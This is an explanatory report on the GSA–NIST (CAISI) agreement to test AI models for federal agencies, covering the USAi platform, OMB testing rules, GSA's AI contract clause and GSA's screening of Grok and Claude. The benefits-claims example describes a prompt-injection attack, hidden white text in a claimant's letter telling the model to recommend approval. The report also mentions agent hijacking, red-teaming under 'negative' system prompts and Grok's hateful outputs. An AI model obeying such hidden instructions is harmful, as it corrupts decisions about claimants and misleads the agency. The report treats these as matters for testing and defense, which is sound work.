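# The GSA–NIST partnership to evaluate AI models for federal agencies

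## The agreement, the two agencies and the USAi platform

On March 18, 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that they would work together on testing artificial intelligence (AI) models before federal staff use them. GSA buys goods and runs shared services for the rest of the government. NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and its AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles its share of the work. CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA, under which it supplies tools and methods for evaluating models on USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to several companies' AI models in one place.

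Federal agencies were already using AI widely by then. Their inventory of AI uses had grown to more than 2,000 entries by December 2025, according to FedTech's *GSA's USAi Platform Helps Agencies Act on the AI Action Plan* (2025). The uses ranged from summarizing documents to detecting fraud and supporting border inspections. A model that summarizes well may still do poorly at choosing which cases an investigator should open first. Developers publish test scores for their models, but those scores rarely cover the work of a particular government office. GSA and NIST want to give agencies a better way to find out how well a model does that work.

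### What GSA and NIST promised

Each agency issued its own release on March 18, and the two lists of promises differ. GSA's release emphasizes the help GSA would receive. CAISI would give it software and guidance for evaluating advanced models, choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and hands-on testing in real federal workflows. The two agencies would then write guidelines and checklists for everyone else. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) doesn't mention benchmarks or checklists but, unlike GSA's release, includes tools for measuring how a model performs after an agency has deployed it.

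| Promise | GSA | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods for evaluating models | Yes | Yes |
| Help in choosing and interpreting benchmarks | Yes | No |
| Testing in real workflows | Yes | Yes |
| Guidelines for assessments before deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Checklists for other agencies | Yes | No |
| Tools for measuring performance after deployment | No | Yes |

The differences probably arose more because separate press offices wrote the announcements than because the agencies understand the deal differently. Still, some of the promises appear in only a single sentence from one agency.

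A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. It might be a thousand multiple-choice questions with an answer key, or a hundred programming problems that a computer can check. Agencies need help choosing benchmarks because a score mainly shows how well a model does on similar tasks, and help interpreting them because a small gap between two models can be due to chance. Hands-on testing in workflows presumably means trying a model on staff's ordinary work and recording the results, though neither agency described a procedure.

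NIST promised methods for evaluating "performance, security, and functionality". Security testing usually includes red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Measurement after deployment depends on telemetry, the data a system automatically records about its use and performance.

Both agencies presented the work as a way of carrying out America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. NIST quoted two passages from the plan. The first calls for CAISI to help develop "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", and the second calls for it to publish guidance that agencies can use to "conduct their own evaluations of AI systems". Under the second passage, the agencies do the evaluating, so CAISI's role in the plan is closer to providing evaluation methods than to inspecting models.

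GSA said the agreement is meant to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". It also expects the work to save money, since agencies would no longer duplicate one another's tests, and to shorten the time from experiment to full deployment. Neither agency described what should happen when testing turns up reasons not to use a model.

### What they left open, and what has appeared since

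Neither release includes a budget, a deadline or a score below which an agency should not use a model. GSA runs its own tests before it admits a model to USAi, but the announcement doesn't give CAISI a vote on admission or give either agency new power to stop a department from using a model it has already chosen. Memoranda of understanding usually record what the parties intend to do and seldom create enforceable duties.

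FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not respond to questions about how GSA evaluates models now, what the scoring rubric would look like and whether the public would see the assessments. In its release, GSA had cited a shared commitment to transparency. FedScoop also found it unclear whether the tests would look for the "ideological biases" that President Trump's order against "woke" AI in government targets.

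The memorandum might clarify some of this, but neither agency included its text in the announcement, and there appears to be no public copy. Outsiders know its terms only from two press releases, so it could contain a budget or timetable that hasn't been made public. One news aggregator says the memorandum was signed on March 27 and drafts are expected by the third quarter of 2026, but the official releases support neither date. On March 18, NIST was already describing the memorandum as signed, and no official mentioned a date for drafts.

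As of early December 2026, almost nine months on, there is no sign of a published guideline, checklist or tool from the agreement. In the running list of CAISI news that NIST keeps, the March memorandum is the only item that mentions GSA, and the same holds for the broader list of AI news from NIST. The agency has meanwhile put out several drafts that an agency testing models could use:

- A draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, numbered AI 800-2, was open for comment until March 31, 2026. NIST announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and it predates the agreement.
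- In August 2026 NIST released AI 200-2, a four-stage method with which organizations can design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, as described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
- On November 24, 2026 came a draft on measuring uplift, roughly the difference that access to an AI system makes to what people can get done. The comment period announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) runs until February 22, 2027.

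The August draft is especially close to what the Action Plan asked for. But nothing in NIST's news lists connects any of the three to GSA, so there is little basis for counting them as products of the agreement. The evidence above is also consistent with GSA using CAISI's methods inside USAi without publishing anything.

One rough comparison for the pace of the GSA agreement is the research agreement that Scale AI signed with the same center in February 2025. Its first benchmark, which tests whether models give help with dangerous chemistry, appeared twenty months later, in October 2026 (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). At the same pace, the GSA agreement would yield its first product around November 2027. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, though, and a checklist should be quicker to write than a chemistry benchmark.

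### The buyer and the measurer

GSA's influence in the partnership comes from its size as a buyer and landlord. GSA said in August 2025 that it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts and manages over 360 million rentable square feet of property. In April 2025 it began OneGov, a program of government-wide deals with technology companies, which has given agencies access to leading AI models at low prices, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools*. If GSA makes a test part of how it buys or offers models, the test reaches many agencies at once.

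NIST has no comparable leverage. It develops voluntary AI standards and guidelines for companies and agencies. It contributes expertise in measurement, which for AI is mostly in CAISI.

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 (the date is from a wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*). In May 2025 the Trump administration was considering renaming it the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). A source who had seen an early draft of the press release told Axios that the center's responsibilities would stay largely the same. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" instead, dropping the word "safety". NIST (2025) described the new center as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research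 on commercial AI systems.

The other name change followed an executive order of September 29, 2026. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed it after a White House summit with technology executives. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center made its agreement with GSA as CAISI, and this report uses that name throughout for simplicity.

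An analysis by the law firm Wiley (2026), *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that SI in the order covers everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, and that the order does not change contracts and other documents that agencies have already issued. An "SI system" in a recent NIST title can therefore be an ordinary chatbot, and the renaming is no reason to think that the terms of the March memorandum have changed. CAISI's leadership and its practice in publishing results have also changed since March, and those changes may matter more.

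What is the center officially for? There are six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.
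- Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways of making a system misbehave).
- Work with other federal agencies on evaluation methods and on evaluations themselves.
- Represent US interests abroad, against what NIST calls burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

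Most of this concerns national security and competition with other countries. Helping a civilian agency decide whether a model can handle its paperwork fits best under the work with other federal agencies. For that work, NIST lists Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community, but not GSA. The list is open-ended, so GSA is not excluded. The Action Plan's passage on agencies' own evaluations describes the agreement almost exactly, but the agreement still seems to be near the edge of the center's official remit.

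The center has staff whose work fits GSA's needs. Of the six teams described in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, Applied Systems is the closest match. It runs field tests that gather users' preferences in real workflows, studies how much AI raises productivity, and checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The Agent Security team does red-teaming and works on agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads cause it to act against its user. A Partnerships team writes guidelines for industry and government.

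It is unclear how much time any of the teams can give to GSA. NIST says the Action Plan gives the center seventeen assignments, and it describes the center's teams as small. As of the page's last update on September 30, 2026, none of the six teams was hiring. These constraints, and the lack of an announced budget for the agreement, are some reason to expect modest output.

### Two things called "pre-deployment" testing

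CAISI is best known for testing developers' models before their public release, mainly for national security risks. This pre-release testing is easy to confuse with the different work it promised GSA. The center announced its first pre-release testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

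By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see its full capabilities. Experts from other parts of the government may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. In June 2026 an executive order widened the government's role by asking for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

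NIST calls these tests "pre-deployment evaluations". In the March announcement, it used a similar phrase, "pre-deployment assessments", for what an agency does or relies on before using a model in its own work. In the agreements with developers, "deployment" means a company's public release of a model, but in the agreement with GSA it means the start of an agency's use of the model, possibly months later.

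The two kinds of testing also have different purposes. Pre-release testers check whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. An agency needs to know whether the model will do a particular job well enough for the staff and documents involved. Pre-release testers may need the model without its safeguards, while the agency needs the product as its staff will get it, including any refusals the safeguards cause. For example, a model that raises no national security concern could still misread half the forms in a benefits office, and the best available tool for summarizing public comments could also be worryingly good at finding software flaws.

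CAISI's skills carry over between these jobs better than its results do. Sound statistics are useful in both, and so are tests for agent hijacking, since an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email endangers the agency using it, regardless of the agent's abilities in chemistry. But officials learn very little about whether a model suits their own office from hearing that CAISI has done a "pre-deployment evaluation" of it. Somebody still has to test that, and GSA expects much of the testing to happen on USAi.

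### USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025. At launch, the service was free for agencies and offered chat, code generation and document summaries. GSA called it an "evaluation suite", and its officials said at the time that federal employees could use it to try out models before deciding what to buy. Testing was therefore part of the platform's purpose seven months before CAISI became involved.

USAi has three parts, which Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described to FedTech in December 2025. A chatbot lets employees use models from different companies in one place, then including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. An application programming interface (API) lets an agency's own software send work to the models without a person typing each request, for example to process a large batch of records. A management console lets administrators decide who may use which model, compare models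 with standard tests and write their own tests.

The console is the part of USAi that matters most for the agreement. According to USAi's *Console*, it gives agencies the USAi team's own tests and benchmarks for performance, accuracy and safety. It also collects telemetry on the topics people ask about, growth in use and real-time costs. Administrators can define types of sensitive data and track how their staff handle them. Tools for testing before deployment and measuring afterwards therefore already exist in some form, and CAISI can add better tests and better ways of interpreting the results.

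Usage data, however, serves a different purpose from test data. Whitman's main example to FedTech was about money. An agency can pay for each token (the small chunks of text that models process) or buy a flat license for each employee, and the license is cheaper above a certain level of use. If a license costs L dollars a month and a million tokens cost T dollars, switching to licenses saves money once the average employee uses more than L/T million tokens a month. Telemetry measures that average directly, but it doesn't directly show whether the summaries were correct, because people can use a tool heavily and still get bad work from it.

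FedTech reported that USAi adds no governance constraints to those built into the underlying models, and that agencies can set their own guardrails or rely on the vendors' controls. Each agency therefore has a lot of responsibility, which makes good testing guidance more valuable than it would be on a stricter platform.

More than 20 agencies had USAi by December 2025, when Whitman told FedTech that it was "too early to tell" what its effects were, partly because of a government shutdown soon after the launch. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, put the number at more than 25 in June 2026, and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. These figures count agencies that have the platform, and GSA has not reported alongside them how many use the console for evaluation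 and how many use only the chatbot.

The free period ended in September 2026. GSA had expected in its budget documents to start charging agencies in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, and around the start of September it changed its website to list the price of USAi as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA did not answer a request for specifics. Agencies that could once test models on USAi for free now have to pay for the platform and for the tokens their tests use. This mildly discourages them from running large tests or repeating tests when a model changes, though the size of the effect is hard to judge without the prices.

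(A company called (US)AI, with parentheses, is unrelated to the platform. It is a Maryland firm that won a OneGov contract in October 2026, as Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported.)

GSA argues that USAi is worth paying for because it saves agencies work. In a webinar on October 27, 2026, Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said that GSA handles "most of the boring work", meaning acquisition and testing, so that agency teams can "just rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). That work includes the months an agency can spend getting an authority to operate, the formal approval it needs before running a new system. Palmer was also working on standardizing telemetry, which would help with the measurement after deployment that NIST promised in March, though he did not connect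 the two in the remarks Bracken quoted.

This pitch is in some tension with the agreement. GSA can reasonably test once, for all agencies, whether a model is secure enough to offer and roughly how capable it is. It cannot know how much harm a wrong answer would do in a veterans' clinic or a tax office, or how often the model gives one on their documents. The Action Plan leaves that assessment to the agencies, and an agency that takes "turn the key" literally may skip it. How much it can skip depends on federal rules and contracts.

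## What federal rules and contracts require to be tested

The main federal rules on testing AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. A third OMB memo deals with political bias in language models, and a GSA contract clause sets terms for vendors. Agencies are strictly required to test a model before using it only if the use counts as "high-impact AI". Most other testing is either optional or required only as far as practicable.

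Both April memos still seem to be in force. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, was applying M-25-21 in late August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). There is no sign of an amendment or replacement since.

### Which uses count as high-impact

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in certain areas. These include civil rights, privacy, housing, credit, jobs, access to critical government services, health and public safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that OMB memo M-25-21 merged the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety.

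The memo also lists fifteen kinds of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the agency's action. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, deciding on benefits, and hiring or firing federal employees. An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official notify its chief AI officer in writing that a particular use doesn't meet the definition. The agency publishes a summary of the decision, and the chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time. Ordinary office work, such as drafting emails, would usually fall outside the high-impact category.

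When a person makes the final decision, whether an AI use is high-impact therefore depends largely on what "a principal basis" means. According to OMB, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But according to a footnote in the memo, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the outcome.

OPM used that leeway in a memo of August 27, 2026, concluding that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and reviewing files before an offer is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that the AI's output is usually not a principal basis for a decision when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the aim was to help "overly cautious" agencies that had treated any AI in hiring as high-impact.

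Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to this part. He told FedScoop that AI used to summarize and recommend applicants will probably greatly affect who gets the job, but the agency would not have to apply the safeguards. He added that several agencies had used the same logic in their latest AI inventories.

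OPM's argument holds if the official goes back to the evidence, though the AI then saves less time. If the official mostly accepts the AI's summary, the summary seems to be the principal basis for the decision. An agency could test this by planting errors in some recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. OMB does not require this test before an agency decides that a use isn't high-impact.

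### Duties before and after deployment

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. Three of them produce evidence about the AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, and monitoring after deployment. The others are training for operators, human oversight, a way for affected people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Agencies had to document these practices by April 3, 2026, about two weeks after GSA and CAISI announced their agreement. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

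Pre-deployment testing must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". Agencies usually can't inspect a commercial model's code or training data, so OMB allows them to send it queries and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back. OMB's memo sets no minimum number of test cases, maximum error rate or required benchmark, so a quick trial of twenty cases might pass, as might a careful study of a thousand.

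The impact assessment makes up for some of this vagueness. The agency must describe the AI's purpose and its expected benefit compared with existing processes, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. It must also cover data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment. An official then signs to accept the risk, and OMB relies on that person's judgment instead of setting a pass mark.

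Monitoring must include testing and periodic human review, where feasible, and agencies must design it to detect changes in the AI system or in how people use it. Agencies must also reassess the system after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Vendors replace commercial models often, so agencies may have to decide several times a year whether a change meets that definition.

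An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a specific system after finding, in writing, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its justification.

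A pilot program is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The pilot exemption is probably the easier route, because no one has to find that testing would do harm and OMB did not define "limited". The memo also excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven practices.

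GSA's own rules are somewhat more specific than OMB's. *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) reports that GSA requires an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and real-world test results before it deploys a high-impact use, such as the face-matching software in Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. The document also reports that by September 2025, more than five months before the agencies announced the March agreement, GSA was preparing joint evaluations with NIST's AI center and the government's cybersecurity agency so that USAi users could run government-wide safety tests.

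### Duties when buying

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to renewals since then. Its testing provisions cover AI purchases in general, whether or not the use is high-impact. It excludes common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. The duties vary in strength:

- When evaluating proposals, agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable".
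- Contracts must, where applicable, let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter.
- In its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as similar as possible to what the AI will process in use.
- Vendors must provide the access and time for these evaluations. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, if it watches closely and gets enough detail to reproduce the results where practicable.
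- Before the bidding, agencies should seek demonstrations under realistic conditions, where practicable.
- OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old one if the new one falls short.

Keeping test data from the vendor matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen without being any better at the task. Agencies also have reason to repeat their tests, because a model's performance may get worse over time. GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists this among the concerns particular to buying AI, along with the possibility that vendors may train models on flawed data.

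These requirements limit how much an agency can rely on GSA's shared testing, although M-25-21 also directs agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance to avoid paying twice.

### The order on ideological bias

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It applies two "Unbiased AI Principles" to the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be nonpartisan, and developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

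OMB implemented the order on December 11, 2025 with memo M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It covers every LLM an agency procures outside national security systems, regardless of use, so it reaches far more products than the rules for high-impact AI. But it requires very little testing. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

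- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer typically summarizes training, known risks and benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency that wants more assurance may also request the vendor's own bias evaluations and methods. OMB's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask the model to argue for a tax increase and then against it, and check whether one answer is longer, warmer or more hedged. Agencies don't have to request the vendor's results or run such tests themselves.

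Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The weak scrutiny may become less of a problem with time, since OMB says agencies should, where practicable, add the new terms to existing contracts before extending them. Self-evaluation seems the more lasting problem. A vendor that chooses both the questions and the scoring can usually find a test on which its model looks neutral.

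OMB also advises agencies to make these terms material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It gives no score or other measure for identifying a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### GSA's contract clause

OMB's memos bind agencies, which need contract terms to bind vendors. GSA published a first draft of such terms on March 6, 2026, as part of a planned update to its Schedule, a standing set of contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Vendors had two weeks to comment. On March 19, the day after the CAISI announcement, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and removed the terms from the update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

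GSA published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on June 17. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments. At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own acquisition regulation without first completing a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Contracting officers decide whether to change existing contracts.

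| Term | March draft | June draft | October version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to test | Automated tests at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | Same, with no advance notice | Automated tests |
| Vendor's duty on bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" at accurate, objective answers |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
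| Vendor's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the order |
| License for "any lawful Government purpose" | Yes | Narrower | No reported change |

The government's right to test changed less than almost anything else. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, allowed the government to assess "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The October clause repeats this list word for word. "Other factors" is broad enough to include whether a model reads an agency's forms correctly, so the clause permits almost any automated test an agency might want, without requiring the agency to run one.

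The March draft also required vendors to supply tools and interfaces that let the government run its benchmarks automatically on the same system its staff used. Vendors had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one, which would leave time to test the replacement. The parties to an individual order could renegotiate the license, but not the testing right.

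The June draft required the government to disclose its benchmarks to a vendor only when it cited bias as the reason for acting against that vendor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

Will's account of the October clause doesn't mention the duty to supply testing tools, so it is unclear whether the clause still includes it. Dropping the duty would matter less for models available through an API, because agencies can send their test questions as ordinary queries. Vendors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods connected with the Unbiased AI Principles. They also have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or reduces accuracy.

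The March draft included a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and banned refusals based on the vendor's own discretionary policies. FedScoop noted that the license's wording echoed the apparent cause of the clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The ban was also hard to reconcile with the government's right to test for safety, because a refusal that a safety tester would count as a success might have breached the contract. GSA narrowed the license in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the change.

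### The objections, and what GSA changed

Vendors mostly objected to being responsible for things they don't control. The June draft applied only where an LLM processes government data. PilieroMazza (2026) attributed this narrowing to industry concerns. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's duties extended through the whole supply chain, including developers and operators with no direct government contract.

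Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of a third party's "probabilistic AI system". The company wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that GSA had no authority to make one for the whole government. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, also quotes the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government. The group said contractors in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

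Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It argued that a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may never handle government data, and has no practical way to meet duties passed down from a contract it never signed.

GSA did not agree to the withdrawal Palantir wanted, but it largely accepted Nvidia's point, and the October clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Prime contractors also don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to developers of fully open models, who publish the code and training data as well as the weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs). That exception doesn't cover models with only published weights, although Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had signed a letter urging the government to protect such models.

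Civil society groups focused on political bias. CDT, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and two other groups named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern in a joint letter. GSA then removed most references to the principles. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who welcomed the change. She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually", though the executive order limits how far GSA can go. Anex-Ries saw "less opportunity for political weaponization" in the new wording but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

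EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, was concerned about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which GSA kept, though she did not object to testing for bias. People could interpret the phrase very differently, and an agency might decide that some content is ideological and drop the vendor because of it.

This last objection seems to me the strongest of the lot, so far as testing is concerned, because GSA's changes hardly touch it.

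GSA relaxed the standard vendors must meet but did not change the list of things the government may test for. It also made suspension easier, since the October wording doesn't require a performance problem.

### An example: deciding benefit claims

Suppose an agency wants an LLM to read disability claims and recommend approval or denial, and a human examiner would make the final decision. OMB lists benefits decisions among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. The agency could try to rebut the presumption by arguing, as OPM did for hiring, that examiners review the evidence independently. That argument would be plausible if examiners read the whole file before they see the recommendation, but much less plausible if they have five minutes to review a hundred pages. Assume that the agency accepts the high-impact label.

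The agency first has to buy the model. M-26-04 requires it to request the four items on bias from the vendor, and M-25-22 requires it to test the competing products as far as practicable. The natural test set is a sample of closed claims that no vendor has seen. If the agency runs 500 of them through a model and the recommendation differs from the final decision in 40, the disagreement rate is 8%.

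No federal rule settles whether 8% is too high. The impact assessment has to compare the AI's expected benefit with the existing process, so a useful next step is to have a second examiner decide the same 500 claims. The model looks fairly good if the two examiners disagree on 12% of them, but poor if they disagree on only 2%. Someone should also read the 40 cases, because some of the original decisions may have been wrong and 35 wrongful denials would be a different problem from 35 wrongful approvals.

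M-25-21 then requires the agency to document possible effects on civil rights and any plans to mitigate unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a test. The agency could change only the claimant's name or sex in a set of files and see whether the recommendations change. If the contract includes GSA's clause, the government has the right to run automated tests of this kind and to suspend use of the model over bad results. After the independent review, an official signs to accept the risk, and the agency can begin using the model.

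CAISI's guidance could help the agency at several points, though neither April memo requires the agency to follow it. CAISI's staff can work out whether 500 claims are enough to distinguish two models with similar scores, and whether a benchmark measures anything relevant to claims. They also work on agent hijacking, which is a concern here because claimants submit their own documents. A claimant could add white text to a medical letter, invisible to the examiner, that instructs the model to recommend approval. A test set of old claims would probably miss this, because few past claimants had any reason to try it.

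Once the model is in use, the agency must keep monitoring it and give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. If the vendor reports a material change to the model, the agency can run the 500 claims again, provided it has kept them secret.

If the agency had rebutted the presumption at the start, M-25-21 would not have required the pre-deployment test, the impact assessment or the monitoring. The agency would still have had to test the vendors' proposals as far as practicable, request the four items on bias and include the applicable evaluation terms in the contract. It could then have used the same model on the same claims without measuring how often the examiners caught its mistakes.

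## How GSA screens models, and the cases of Grok and Claude

GSA was already screening models when it signed the agreement with CAISI. Since USAi launched in August 2025, a model has had to go through three evaluations before agencies can try it there. GSA has described the evaluations only in interviews and short statements, so outsiders know the general procedure but not the test questions or the pass marks.

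Two cases suggest how much test results affect GSA's decisions. Agencies can buy Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, through a GSA contract, but GSA kept it off USAi, reportedly over safety. GSA removed Anthropic's Claude from USAi and its contracts on the day of a presidential order, with no reported test result against the model. It restored Claude after a court ruling.

### The three evaluations

A GSA official outlined three evaluations just before the launch, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. The first covers safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions. The third is red-teaming, which the official described as a test of durability.

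Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, gave more detail that month in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA tests a model under several system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a user types anything. Testers first run the model with no system prompt to see how it behaves "in a neutral fashion". They then add a system prompt, followed by a "negative" one. Whitman didn't define "negative", but such a prompt presumably pushes the model to misbehave.

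This design is sensible, given Grok's failure shortly before. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on Musk's social network X, apparently after someone added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. Testers who tried only one harmless system prompt would probably have missed that weakness.

Testing a model in several configurations also produces several failure rates. Suppose testers send a model 200 requests for hateful content in each configuration, and it complies with 2 under an ordinary system prompt, 14 with no system prompt and 90 under a negative one. Its failure rates are then 1%, 7% and 45%. GSA has not said which of these rates must be low, or how low.

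Some selection happens before any test, so a model can be missing from USAi without having failed one. GSA officials described the agency as a "curator of sorts" that focuses mainly on American models. GSA runs the models in its own accounts on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a model that none of the three offers is harder to test. Grok 3 became a practical candidate once Microsoft offered it. In FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), Whitman acknowledged that a specialized model needed by a few offices might never become a priority for a shared platform.

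GSA appears to have published some of its test code. FedScoop found a project called ViolentUTF-API on GSA's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. A GSA-affiliated user working on that project was also working on a related one, ViolentUTF, which included a guide to red-teaming for harms such as toxicity and misinformation. A paper associated with ViolentUTF mentioned a trial at a large US government department. The code mainly shows how testers could send prompts and collect answers. It doesn't establish which prompts GSA used for USAi, or that GSA used this tool to approve models.

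GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it was testing for misinformation, using other red-teaming tools or looking at models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Who approves a model

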